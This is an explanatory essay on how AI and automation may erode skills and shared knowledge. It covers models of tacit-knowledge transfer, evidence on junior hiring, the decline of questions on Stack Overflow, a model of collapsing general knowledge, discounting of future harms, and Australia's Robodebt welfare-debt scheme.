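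In practice, firms recover some of the cost of training, because not every trainee leaves and competitors can't always tell who is good. But hiring a beginner can benefit outsiders in another way. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) describes a 2014 field experiment in which Amanda Pallais found that giving inexperienced workers a job reveals their ability to the whole market. The workers benefit from that information, but they can't pay a firm to take a chance on them, so firms hire fewer beginners than would be efficient.

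When experienced doctors lose skill, the harm is hard to see. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma goes home reassured. If cancer appears years later, the patient would have to show that the growth was visible at the time and that a doctor less used to AI would have found it.

### Learning from the best people in the field

Much of what a good lawyer or surgeon knows is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people can't fully put into words and that others learn by working beside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating entry-level work affects this knowledge.

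In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill. To produce anything, an expert needs several routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by novices. A novice who works for an expert acquires that expert's skill, so novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting less pay. Wages cannot fall below zero, and even at zero, more novices want to work for the top experts than those experts have places for. Experts in the middle pay novices a positive wage. The least skilled experts can't afford to hire anyone, so they produce nothing.

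If machines can do more of the routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer need go to less skilled experts, some of whom can afford to hire for the first time. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are producing. But some of the next generation learn from worse teachers and later pass on what they learned.

Suppose a top expert with a skill of 100 employs four novices, and an ordinary expert with a skill of 60 employs none. The next generation will have an average skill of 100. If automation halves the number of novices the top expert needs and the other two go to the ordinary expert, the average falls to 80. All four novices still have jobs, so the change would not show up in employment figures.

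Ide shows that the total income of present and future generations, with future income discounted, can fall as a result. The loss comes from the floor on wages. Automation makes expertise more valuable, so novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts. But they have no money and can't borrow, so they can offer only their labour, which automation has made less useful. The experts therefore ignore much of what the lost places would have been worth to the novices.

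Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best experts enough supervision time, they can take on more projects and employ more novices in total, even though each project needs fewer. The experts' skills then spread faster and growth rises. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also helps. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but calls that evidence preliminary.

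In the model, novices acquire their mentor's full skill and can acquire it only from the mentor. If AI can teach some tacit knowledge, or lets a graduate at a minor firm see how the best people work, the loss would be smaller. No study has yet tracked whether AI changes whom junior workers learn from.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Hiring data offer an indirect view. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest,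 up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Employers mostly reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists people. Base pay did not adjust, which would fit with beginners being unable to keep their jobs by accepting less. But pay is slow to fall for many reasons, and another study by Azar and colleagues estimates that starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% at firms exposed to AI.

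Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some exposed occupations were already following a different trend before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they adjust for how much education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the paper's first version appeared in 2025. That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

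Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (a rank correlation of 0.77). When they considered each factor separately, a job exposure two standard deviations higher, whether to AI or to remote work, predicted a junior share of new hires about five percentage points lower by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

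Their explanation is that beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. In one study they cite, software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18% more feedback. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, which also supports their explanation. Temple University (2026) reports a study by Joshua Mask in which new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but AI exposure had no consistent negative effect.

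Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work doesn't explain why the decline is concentrated where AI does people's tasks for them. Lambert and Schindler study the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data to count young people in work up to June 2026, when AI was much more capable. AI may therefore have added to a decline that remote work began, but nobody has yet convincingly separated the two effects.

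The remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic, because managers can learn to train people remotely. But if firms have stopped hiring beginners because AI does their work, better supervision won't bring the jobs back. These studies show that fewer young people are getting the jobs in which they would have gained skill, though none of them measures skill itself.

### What if the machine is better and always available?

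People often give up skills without harm. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors did, and their clients are no worse off. If AI finds more adenomas than any doctor and is always available, it shouldn't matter that the doctor has lost the skill. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes.

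Assuming AI caused the fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the Polish figures can be used to calculate how good and how available AI must be to make up for it. If detection with AI is *a*% and AI is available for a share *s* of examinations, the average detection rate, in percent, is *sa* + (1 − *s*) × 22.4. This exceeds the original 28.4 only if *s* is greater than 6/(*a* − 22.4).

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Those trials don't show whether the 8.1 points should be added to the doctors' original rate or to their later, lower rate.

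| Detection with AI | AI must be available for more than |
|---|---|
| 36.5% (8.1 points above the original rate) | 43% of examinations |
| 30.5% (8.1 points above the lower rate) | 74% of examinations |
| 25.3% (the rate in Poland) | No availability is enough |

If the AI is as good as in the top row and nearly always on, the objection is right about the average patient. But to know which row applies, a hospital needs a record of how its doctors performed before they had AI. Once every doctor has trained with AI, no such record exists for new staff, and comparing days with and without it can make a mediocre system look useful.

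Outages are the clearest case where a lost skill matters. A hospital bears some of the cost of its own outages, so it has a reason to keep a few people who can manage without AI. It may instead plan to borrow such people from elsewhere in an emergency. That works if one hospital's system fails, but not if a shared supplier fails and hundreds of hospitals need the same few experts at once. Each hospital that saves money by cutting back on practice also leaves fewer experts for the others to borrow. Although a supplier can restore service within hours, training replacements for people who never learned the skill takes years.

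Unfamiliar cases cause trouble even when the AI is running. In the Norwegian trial, 13% of the patients had inflammatory bowel disease, in which dangerous changes to the bowel wall can look different from ordinary growths. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the AI's training images may not have prepared it to detect these changes. A doctor has to notice what the AI fails to mark, and she learns what is abnormal by examining many ordinary patients attentively. If the AI handles the ordinary patients for her, she may be less prepared for the exceptions.

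The remaining weakness is in checking the AI's work. Suppose AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 pieces of code, and a skilled programmer catches 80% of them, leaving ten. If the next generation of programmers catches only 40%, 30 mistakes get through. A better AI that makes only 20 mistakes would still leave 12. The AI must make fewer than 17, about a third of the original number, before fewer mistakes get through than at the start. Rapid progress could achieve that, but the quiz results suggest that checking is the ability most at risk, since the gap between the groups was widest on finding errors.

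A second AI could do the checking instead, but it is less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the tests of AI judges, three leading models from different companies together gave little more evidence than one. A person who understands the work also still has to judge whether the checker is any good.

### Paying for practice

Professional bodies can require practice that no employer would pay for. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in 2019 and has since published a curriculum for the safe use of AI. It could also ask doctors to work regularly without AI. Norway has a national registry of colonoscopy results, which could reveal a decline in unaided detection if it recorded which procedures were done without AI.

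If AI really adds eight percentage points to the detection rate, then about eight more of every 100 patients examined without it go home with an undetected adenoma. A hospital that schedules practice days without AI would be accepting that harm to its own patients partly to benefit other hospitals and later patients. The case for practice days is therefore strongest where the AI adds little, as it did for the experienced Norwegian doctors.

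Some AI companies offer learning modes that explain more and do less of the work. Few programmers will use them when facing a deadline unless their employer allows time for it, and an employer that expects its programmers to leave has little reason to allow that time.

The law graduate needed 10 to cover the firm's loss on a year that would have earned her 50 later. For beginners like her, a public loan repaid from those later earnings would be enough, and so would a subsidy to the firm, like Pigou's bounties. But outsiders can't inspect tacit knowledge, so a firm could take the money and give her a year of work that taught her nothing, and neither the lender nor the government could easily tell.

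## Stack Overflow and the knowledge left to later generations

Since 2008, programmers have posted questions on Stack Overflow, a free website where volunteers answer them. Anyone who later has the same problem can find the answer through a search engine, along with comments from people who tried it. A programmer who asks an AI system instead gets an answer in seconds, but nobody else sees it.

Wages reflect at least part of the value of a personal skill, but a public answer mostly helps strangers who pay nothing for it, including some who have not yet learned to program.

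### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports monthly counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete questions from the early years, so the real fall is probably steeper.

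The decline in questions began well before ChatGPT. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* describes complaints about moderators who were rude to beginners and closed their questions as duplicates. But between the peak and November 2022, questions fell by only about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

The best evidence that AI caused the faster decline covers its first six months. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less use for ChatGPT or less access to it. Two were mathematics sites, a subject the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Comparing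 the sites week by week removes the effect of anything that affected them all at once, such as a holiday.

Relative to the comparison sites, posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell by 15% on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end. Questions alone fell by about 10%, a result that was only weakly significant. Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider their 25% estimate a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too.

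Researchers can't repeat this comparison for the much larger fall since then. Later models are good at mathematics, and Russian and Chinese users have capable models of their own, so the four sites no longer show what would have happened without AI. The case for blaming AI for the decline after 2023 is that it was much faster than before, and that nobody has proposed another cause large enough to explain it.

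### Did only the easy questions go?

Early evidence suggests that the decline in posting was not limited to trivial questions, whose loss would matter little to later readers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how readers voted on posts. They also found that experienced users cut back by more than a fifth relative to the comparison sites, while first-time posters cut back by only 8%. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp drop among first-time posters.

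Over a longer period, the mix of questions did change. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to sort questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic and about 15% were advanced. Three years later, 7% were basic and 54% were advanced. The basic questions that disappeared were mostly on common topics, for which AI models had plenty of training data.

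Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists, but they measure its share of questions, and the total number of questions has fallen sharply. If the shares for Python applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by about 99%.

The evidence for Wikipedia is thinner. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues in which people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline after ChatGPT's release on Reddit, which people use more for conversation.

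### A company that earns more as its questions dry up

Some of the knowledge missing from Stack Overflow may have moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that programmers may be reasoning through the same problems in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them. Outsiders would still lose access to the answers, but that would be a smaller loss than if nobody had recorded them.

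Stack Overflow's own defence is similar. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who wrote that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with its disappearance. In the company's latest survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions. The company adds that AI models learn from its archive, so many developers still receive its answers indirectly. This is true of old answers, but it does little for someone using a tool released last month, about which few people have posted.

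New questions on Stack Overflow fell by 78% in the year to December 2025, but the fall has not shown up as a loss in the accounts. Techzine reports that the site's owner announced 12% revenue growth, to $95 million, for Stack Overflow and another education business combined, and attributed the growth mainly to Stack Overflow. The company sells a private version of its software, which it says 20,000 organisations use to collect their staff's knowledge. Employers will pay for answers that help their own teams, but the public site depended on people who answered strangers' questions for free.

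### A model of knowledge that people make by accident

Acemoglu and two colleagues at MIT built a mathematical model of how this could go wrong over generations. A person in the model needs two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. The first is *general knowledge*, which many people can use, such as how a disease works. The second is knowledge of her own situation, such as which symptoms a particular patient has. In the model, knowing the patient's symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

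When people study their own situation, they also produce a little general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own program and also learns something about the software that others could use. Her contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect her, so she decides how hard to work based only on what she gains from solving her own problem.

In the model, AI gives a person advice about her own situation. The better the advice, the less she gains by working the problem out herself, so she puts in less effort. She loses nothing by this, but other people no longer get the general knowledge her effort would have produced.

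The stock also needs constant renewal, because new diseases appear and software changes. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, which is one divided by the variance of the error in people's best estimate. If the present generation adds *c* to it, and the world changes by an amount with variance *d* before the next generation arrives, the next generation inherits a precision *X*′ given by

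1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *c*) + *d*

Suppose the stock *X* is 4 and *d* is 0.05. A contribution of 1 keeps the stock at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI halves the contribution to 0.5, the next generation inherits a stock of about 3.7. If contributions stayed at 0.5, the stock would settle at 2.9. In the model it falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own case, so they reduce their effort again.

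### When the stock runs down to nothing

Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The *elasticity of effort* is how much effort changes, in percent, when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge can collapse completely at a finite level of AI accuracy only if the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by 34%, which is a strong response.

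The number 4 comes from the case where very little general knowledge is left. If the stock halves, the reward for effort falls to about 71%, and the contribution needed to maintain the stock falls to a quarter, since a poor estimate has less precision to lose when the world changes. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to half, still more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

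Above 4, a community using only moderately accurate AI keeps its general knowledge if it starts above a critical level, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises that level, and past a certain accuracy a community loses its general knowledge however much it starts with. The change is abrupt, since with slightly less accurate AI, a community that started with enough knowledge would have kept a substantial stock.

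Nobody knows whether real elasticities are that high. Kallel and El Louadi note that the paper doesn't estimate the elasticity its main result depends on, and they expect it to differ between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort in medicine is less elastic because doctors must complete years of training whatever AI can do. The Stack Overflow figures support one step in the argument, that people with AI contribute less in public, but don't show that people's decisions have got worse.

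### Better advice and worse decisions

AI can become too accurate for people's long-run good even when the elasticity is low. The table gives solutions to the paper's equations for one arbitrary set of parameters with an elasticity of 2. Each row shows how often people are right once general knowledge has settled at its new level.

| AI's advice on a person's own case is right | General part right | Own case right | Both right |
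|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 97% | 57% | 55% |
| 53% of the time | 92% | 70% | 64% |
| 68% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| 81% | 68% | 86% | 59% |
| 87% | 52% | 91% | 47% |
| 95% | 25% | 96% | 24% |

(In the paper's notation, α = 1.5, σ² = 2, Σ² = 0.1, λ_I = 1, λ_G·I = 30 and ΔX = 1.)

At first, better advice prevents many mistakes about people's own cases. Later, few such mistakes remain, and each further loss of general knowledge spoils decisions that would otherwise have been good. In the third row, people already put in only about an eighth of the effort they would without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, welfare always has a single such peak, although it may occur where there is no AI.

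The first people to receive the most accurate AI inherit the general knowledge in the top row and combine it with the advice in the bottom row, so they get both parts right 93% of the time. Anyone who judged the technology by its results in those years would call it a great success.

Modern AI systems can also supply a great deal of general knowledge. In the basic model this doesn't help, because AI can only pass on what people have produced, and only people can renew that knowledge.

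### Sharing more, or limiting accuracy

Pooling knowledge better always helps in the model. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives public forums and open repositories as examples. A larger community turns the same effort per person into more general knowledge, which makes effort more worthwhile. This protection is limited, because how accurate AI can become before the community's knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the community's size. Growing from a thousand members to a million raises that threshold as much as growing from a million to a billion.

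AI might also pool knowledge itself, for instance by linking scattered findings that no person would have connected. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by letting the effective size of the community grow exponentially with AI accuracy. Their warning about highly accurate AI still holds if the growth rate is less than half the elasticity of effort, but it may not hold if AI improves pooling faster than that.

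Private systems that employers buy have the opposite effect. In the model, people live on separate islands and share general knowledge only with others on their island. If programmers record answers in company wikis instead of on a public site, each company becomes an island, and its staff solve problems that another company has already solved.

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a policy that limits the accuracy of the AI's advice by adding random noise. If general knowledge has already fallen below the critical level, a regulator would first suppress the advice altogether until people had rebuilt that knowledge. It would then allow advice up to the accuracy that is best in the long run.

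A cap on AI accuracy would leave people alive now worse off. In the example, limiting an AI that could be right 95% of the time to 68% would leave the first generation right 76% of the time instead of 93%, while later generations would be right about both parts 66% of the time instead of 24%. The paper judges policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so what happens to any finite number of early generations does not affect the result. Voters and customers would weigh those early losses very differently. A cap would also have to cover models that people can download and run themselves.

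Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposed cap politically infeasible and prefer better pooling of knowledge that people have checked. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares the cap to tampering with the food supply to make children forage.

### Who is missing from the model?

Robbins's more basic objection is that everyone in the model is the same age, has the same motives and disappears after one period. Real communities include older people who teach and correct others for reasons other than solving their own problems. Robbins compares them to grandmothers. Anthropologists have found that about a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive, and some think their help to younger relatives explains why humans live so long. AI advice gives such people no reason to stop teaching, because they weren't doing it for the benefit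 that AI replaces.

In the equation, dedicated experts would add a fixed amount to *c* in every period. Suppose that in the example they contribute just 1% of what the whole community contributed before AI. With advice that is right 95% of the time, people would then get both parts right about 55% of the time, as often as with no AI, instead of 24%. A small group matters this much because a little new information improves people's estimates a great deal when knowledge is scarce.

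Acemoglu and colleagues don't model overlapping generations, but they answer part of this objection in an extension about *synthetic data* (data generated by AI systems). Synthetic data also adds a fixed amount to *c*, and they prove that general knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. The same proof would apply to Robbins's experts if their contribution really were fixed.

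Today's experts were once beginners, so if fewer beginners acquire skill, as some of the evidence on programmers suggests, there will be fewer experts in thirty years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that Stack Overflow's most active contributors, those with more than 100 earlier posts, also cut back by about 15%, and that experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions. They tentatively suggest that a good answer wins less recognition when fewer people visit. If so, AI has weakened the recognition that sustained the site without pay.

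Acemoglu and colleagues' answer on synthetic data is strongest where AI output can't be checked automatically. They accept that AI can discover things that are new and correct in games, mathematical proofs and other areas with a definite test. Elsewhere they expect it to recycle its own mistakes. However, they hold the amount of synthetic data constant while the AI's advice improves. The data is likely to grow as the advice improves, and if AI discovery improves quickly enough, general knowledge could grow while human effort declines. One of Kallel and El Louadi's main criticisms is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, but only the basic version makes that assumption.

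Some people study a subject because they enjoy it or because their profession expects it. The paper doesn't model these motives directly, but they would make effort less elastic, and the paper shows that a low enough elasticity prevents the sudden collapse. It doesn't show how many people with these motives a field would need to prevent it.

The model also leaves out what people do with the time they save. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that programmers freed from routine problems may take on harder ones and produce more general knowledge than before. They regard this as a test that could refute the model. The estimated fall in advanced questions on Stack Overflow doesn't suggest that this is happening, but the results could appear in research papers or free software instead.

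### Why later generations can't make an offer

The short lives in the model make it less realistic, but they isolate a problem that better pooling can't remove. General knowledge that one generation produces becomes available only to the next. If everyone alive agreed to study harder, all the benefit would go to people who haven't been born, so the living have no reason to make such an agreement with each other.

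Coase's farmer could pay the cattle-raiser to give up a steer. The last generation in the example would presumably pay a lot to be right 66% of the time instead of 24%, but when the decision is made, its members have no money and can't sign a contract, boycott the AI company or sue it.

Real generations overlap, which reduces the problem somewhat. A 25-year-old programmer may need the answers that others write over the next forty years, and parents care how their children will live. But a young programmer who wanted to pay for future answers would still have to persuade millions of others to share the cost, and most of the people who would benefit in a hundred years have not been born.

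### What $1 million in 50 years is worth today

Even a decision-maker who does count a distant harm usually counts it at less than its full size. At a *discount rate* of 5%, a dollar today is worth as much as $1.05 next year, because that is what it could earn if invested. A harm of $1 million in 50 years therefore weighs

$1,000,000 / 1.05^50 ≈ $87,000

The choice of discount rate greatly affects how much a harm decades away counts today. At 2% a year, a $1 million harm 50 years from now has a present value of about $372,000. At 5%, the same harm 100 years from now has a present value of about $7,600.

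Discounting money makes sense because $87,000 invested today at 5% will grow to about $1 million in 50 years, which could then compensate the victims. But they benefit only if someone invests the money. If a firm saves $100,000 by causing the harm and spends it all, the victims lose $1 million without compensation. We also can't tell from the interest rate whether a person's suffering matters less because she will be born later.

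The $87,000 also affects the firm's decision only if someone alive today bears the loss. Suppose a $50,000 precaution would prevent the harm. A firm that owned the damaged asset would buy the precaution to avoid losing $87,000. If the harm is that later programmers lack general knowledge, nobody's wealth falls today, so the firm compares the $50,000 cost with a loss of zero.

Pigou's landlord had a reason to protect soil that he would rent out again, and being able to sell an asset can give its owner a reason to care about its value even after the owner's death. If poor management will make a forest's timber worth $1 million less in 50 years, a well-informed buyer who discounts at 5% a year will pay about $87,000 less for the forest now. This holds even if the buyer plans to sell in ten years, because the next buyer will also consider the timber's future value. Similarly, an elderly shareholder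 can gain from a factory that will earn most of its profits after she dies, because younger investors will pay her for those profits today. But buyers discount the distant future and may also misjudge it.

Stack Overflow's archive is an asset of this kind, and its owner has some reason to keep it useful. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement to use the site's content in its models. The owner has also launched a service where AI agents can share and check solutions. This might replace some of the lost public record if the solutions are good and outsiders can read them. But the owner collects only a small part of what a public answer is worth, because most readers pay nothing.

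AI companies may come to own more of the future value of general knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the company receives the questions and corrections that users used to post in public. A company that expects to sell advice for decades has a reason to learn from them and to pay experts to update what is out of date. General knowledge would then have an owner, and some of it would have a price. But competitors and people who can't afford the service would have no access to the company's knowledge, and the more it collected, the harder it would be for a newcomer to build a rival collection.

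## Australia's automated welfare debts and the loss of checking in public agencies

Public agencies also depend on knowledge they can't sell, such as how to check a decision and when to doubt a computer's figure. The Australian government made little use of that knowledge between 2015 and 2019, when it demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. Many of the debts were false. The scheme, commonly called Robodebt, relied on a program that compared the income recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office.

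Robodebt used fixed rules rather than AI. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* explains that these rules stayed in place until a person changed them. The scheme is still a useful precedent because a government automated decisions that officials used to make. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

### How averaging produced false debts

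Australian welfare law bases a person's entitlement on what she earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the automated system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the system treated her as overpaid.

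Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $16,900 for the year, which the system averages to $650 a fortnight. If she can earn $150 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that, the system calculates an overpayment of $250 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for $3,250 plus a 10% penalty, although she declared her income correctly and owes nothing.

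Averaging works for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and more than 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of these people may still have owed money, though not the averaged amount.

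Staff rarely used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, the recipient usually agreed to it, and other information suggested that her income had been regular.

### Removing the people who checked

A compliance officer who saw a discrepancy used to contact the recipient, read her file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from her employer. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year of records, according to Self Employed Australia. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, and the department planned to handle most of them without staff. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

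The letters told people to go online and explain the discrepancy. If a recipient didn't reply, or the system didn't accept her explanation, the system averaged her income and raised a debt. She therefore had to prove that she owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told her to keep. The department could have asked her employer for the same information, but that would have taken an officer's time.

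In a 2015 pilot covering 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The inquiry concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, about 60% of cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped the brief.

Staff who were still involved had less power to correct mistakes. A whistleblower reported in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence recipients had already provided. In testimony reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), someone helping a recipient described asking Centrelink, the department's benefits service, about calls from debt collectors. Staff first suggested the calls were a scam, but later said the computer was making them and nobody could override it.

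In February 2017 the department put a person back into the process by adding a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but it did not require that person to find out what the recipient had earned. Averaging still contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

### False debts counted as savings

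Managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. By that measure, the student's $3,250 counted as a success if she paid it. She couldn't get her benefits from anyone else.

About 20% of the letters sent under the scheme between July and December 2016 led to no debt. Newspapers called this a 20% error rate, the figure that critics used most. But the other 80% included debts based on averaging, so the true error rate was probably much higher. The department couldn't work it out from its records, which showed how many people had a debt but not how many of those debts were real.

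Other people's incentives favoured the same outcome. The department paid its debt collectors a commission on what they recovered. The expected savings helped the government to promise a balanced budget in the 2016 election campaign. Ministers described welfare fraud as a serious problem, although the inquiry heard evidence that there was very little of it.

The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions. This was one warning that did show up in the accounts, and it became clear that the scheme would never save what the government had promised. The table uses the commission's figures for 2014–15 to 2021–22, as the Attorney-General's Department reports them, and adds the later settlement.

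| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772 |
| Savings achieved | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net loss in the commission's accounts | 565 |
| Second settlement, including legal and administrative costs | up to 549 |
| Net loss after the second settlement | up to 1,114 |

Most of this cost appeared only after people had sued. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. These sums mostly reversed debts that people had never owed. Compensation for the harm itself was much smaller. A first class action led to payments of about $112 million in 2022. According to the *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) from Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, the applicants later appealed because further evidence had convinced them that this settlement was unfair.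 The Federal Court approved another $475 million in June 2026, along with $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, which suggests that the $1.751 billion already includes the $746 million in refunds.

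The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths. Services Australia could not provide a number, and the commission accepted that a reliable one would be hard to collect.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. The Department of Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal, and Cabinet approved a measure that was described as making no change to how officials assessed income. The next table, based mainly on the Attorney-General's Department's chronology, shows how long after the scheme's start on 1 July 2015 later warnings came.

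| Channel | Time since start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff (early 2016) | Under a year | Management carried on |
| Press and public complaints (December 2016) | 1 year 5 months | The department paused some averaging and added the manual step |
| Tribunal decision (March 2017) | 1 year 8 months | The department did not appeal, and carried on |
| Ombudsman's report (April 2017) | 1 year 9 months | Officials quoted it in the scheme's defence |
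| First Federal Court case (February 2019) | 3 years 7 months | The department sought better legal advice |
| End of debts based only on averaging (November 2019) | 4 years 4 months | A class action began the same day |
| Royal commission's report (July 2023) | 8 years | The government accepted most of the recommendations |
| Second settlement approved (June 2026) | Almost 11 years | Payments expected from October 2026 |

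The government responded most quickly to journalists, but mainly on the faults that were embarrassing it. The minister made the website easier to use but left income averaging in place. Critics of Facebook's news feed expected companies to behave the same way.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, identified the central fault when he ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department's own lawyers found no error in his reasoning. But the tribunal did not publish such decisions, and because the department never appealed, no higher court considered the question. The department could lose to each person who challenged a debt and keep billing everyone else. If one recipient in 50 appealed and won, for example, it would lose only 2% of the false debts. This is an example of harm that victims rarely trace or pursue, although here the department knew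 who the victims were.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have covered all the cases at once. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from his office, then falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the process to address the advice. In 2019 the head of Human Services persuaded a later Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a second report, telling him that the legal position was "not uncertain". An outside law firm had advised otherwise in August 2018, but Social Services had left that advice in draft and had not acted on it.

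The court cases succeeded largely because the government had to prepare a defence. Shortly after a recipient, Masterton, sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt, and the commission found that the department tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging. But its lawyers had to assess her chances, which they thought were good, and they recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the whole scheme. Preparing the request took five months. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived in September 2019, and averaging ended eight weeks later.

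Australia had several channels that didn't depend on prices, and most of them detected the fault within two years. They failed to stop the scheme because they relied on the department to disclose its legal advice or to apply a ruling about one person to everyone else.

### What an agency loses when it stops checking

Institutional capacity includes experienced staff, usable records, the habit of reviewing decisions and the authority to correct them. Deskilling, which affects individual doctors and programmers, is only part of the loss of this capacity. An agency may employ people who could find an error but give them no time to look for it, or keep no record that would show it.

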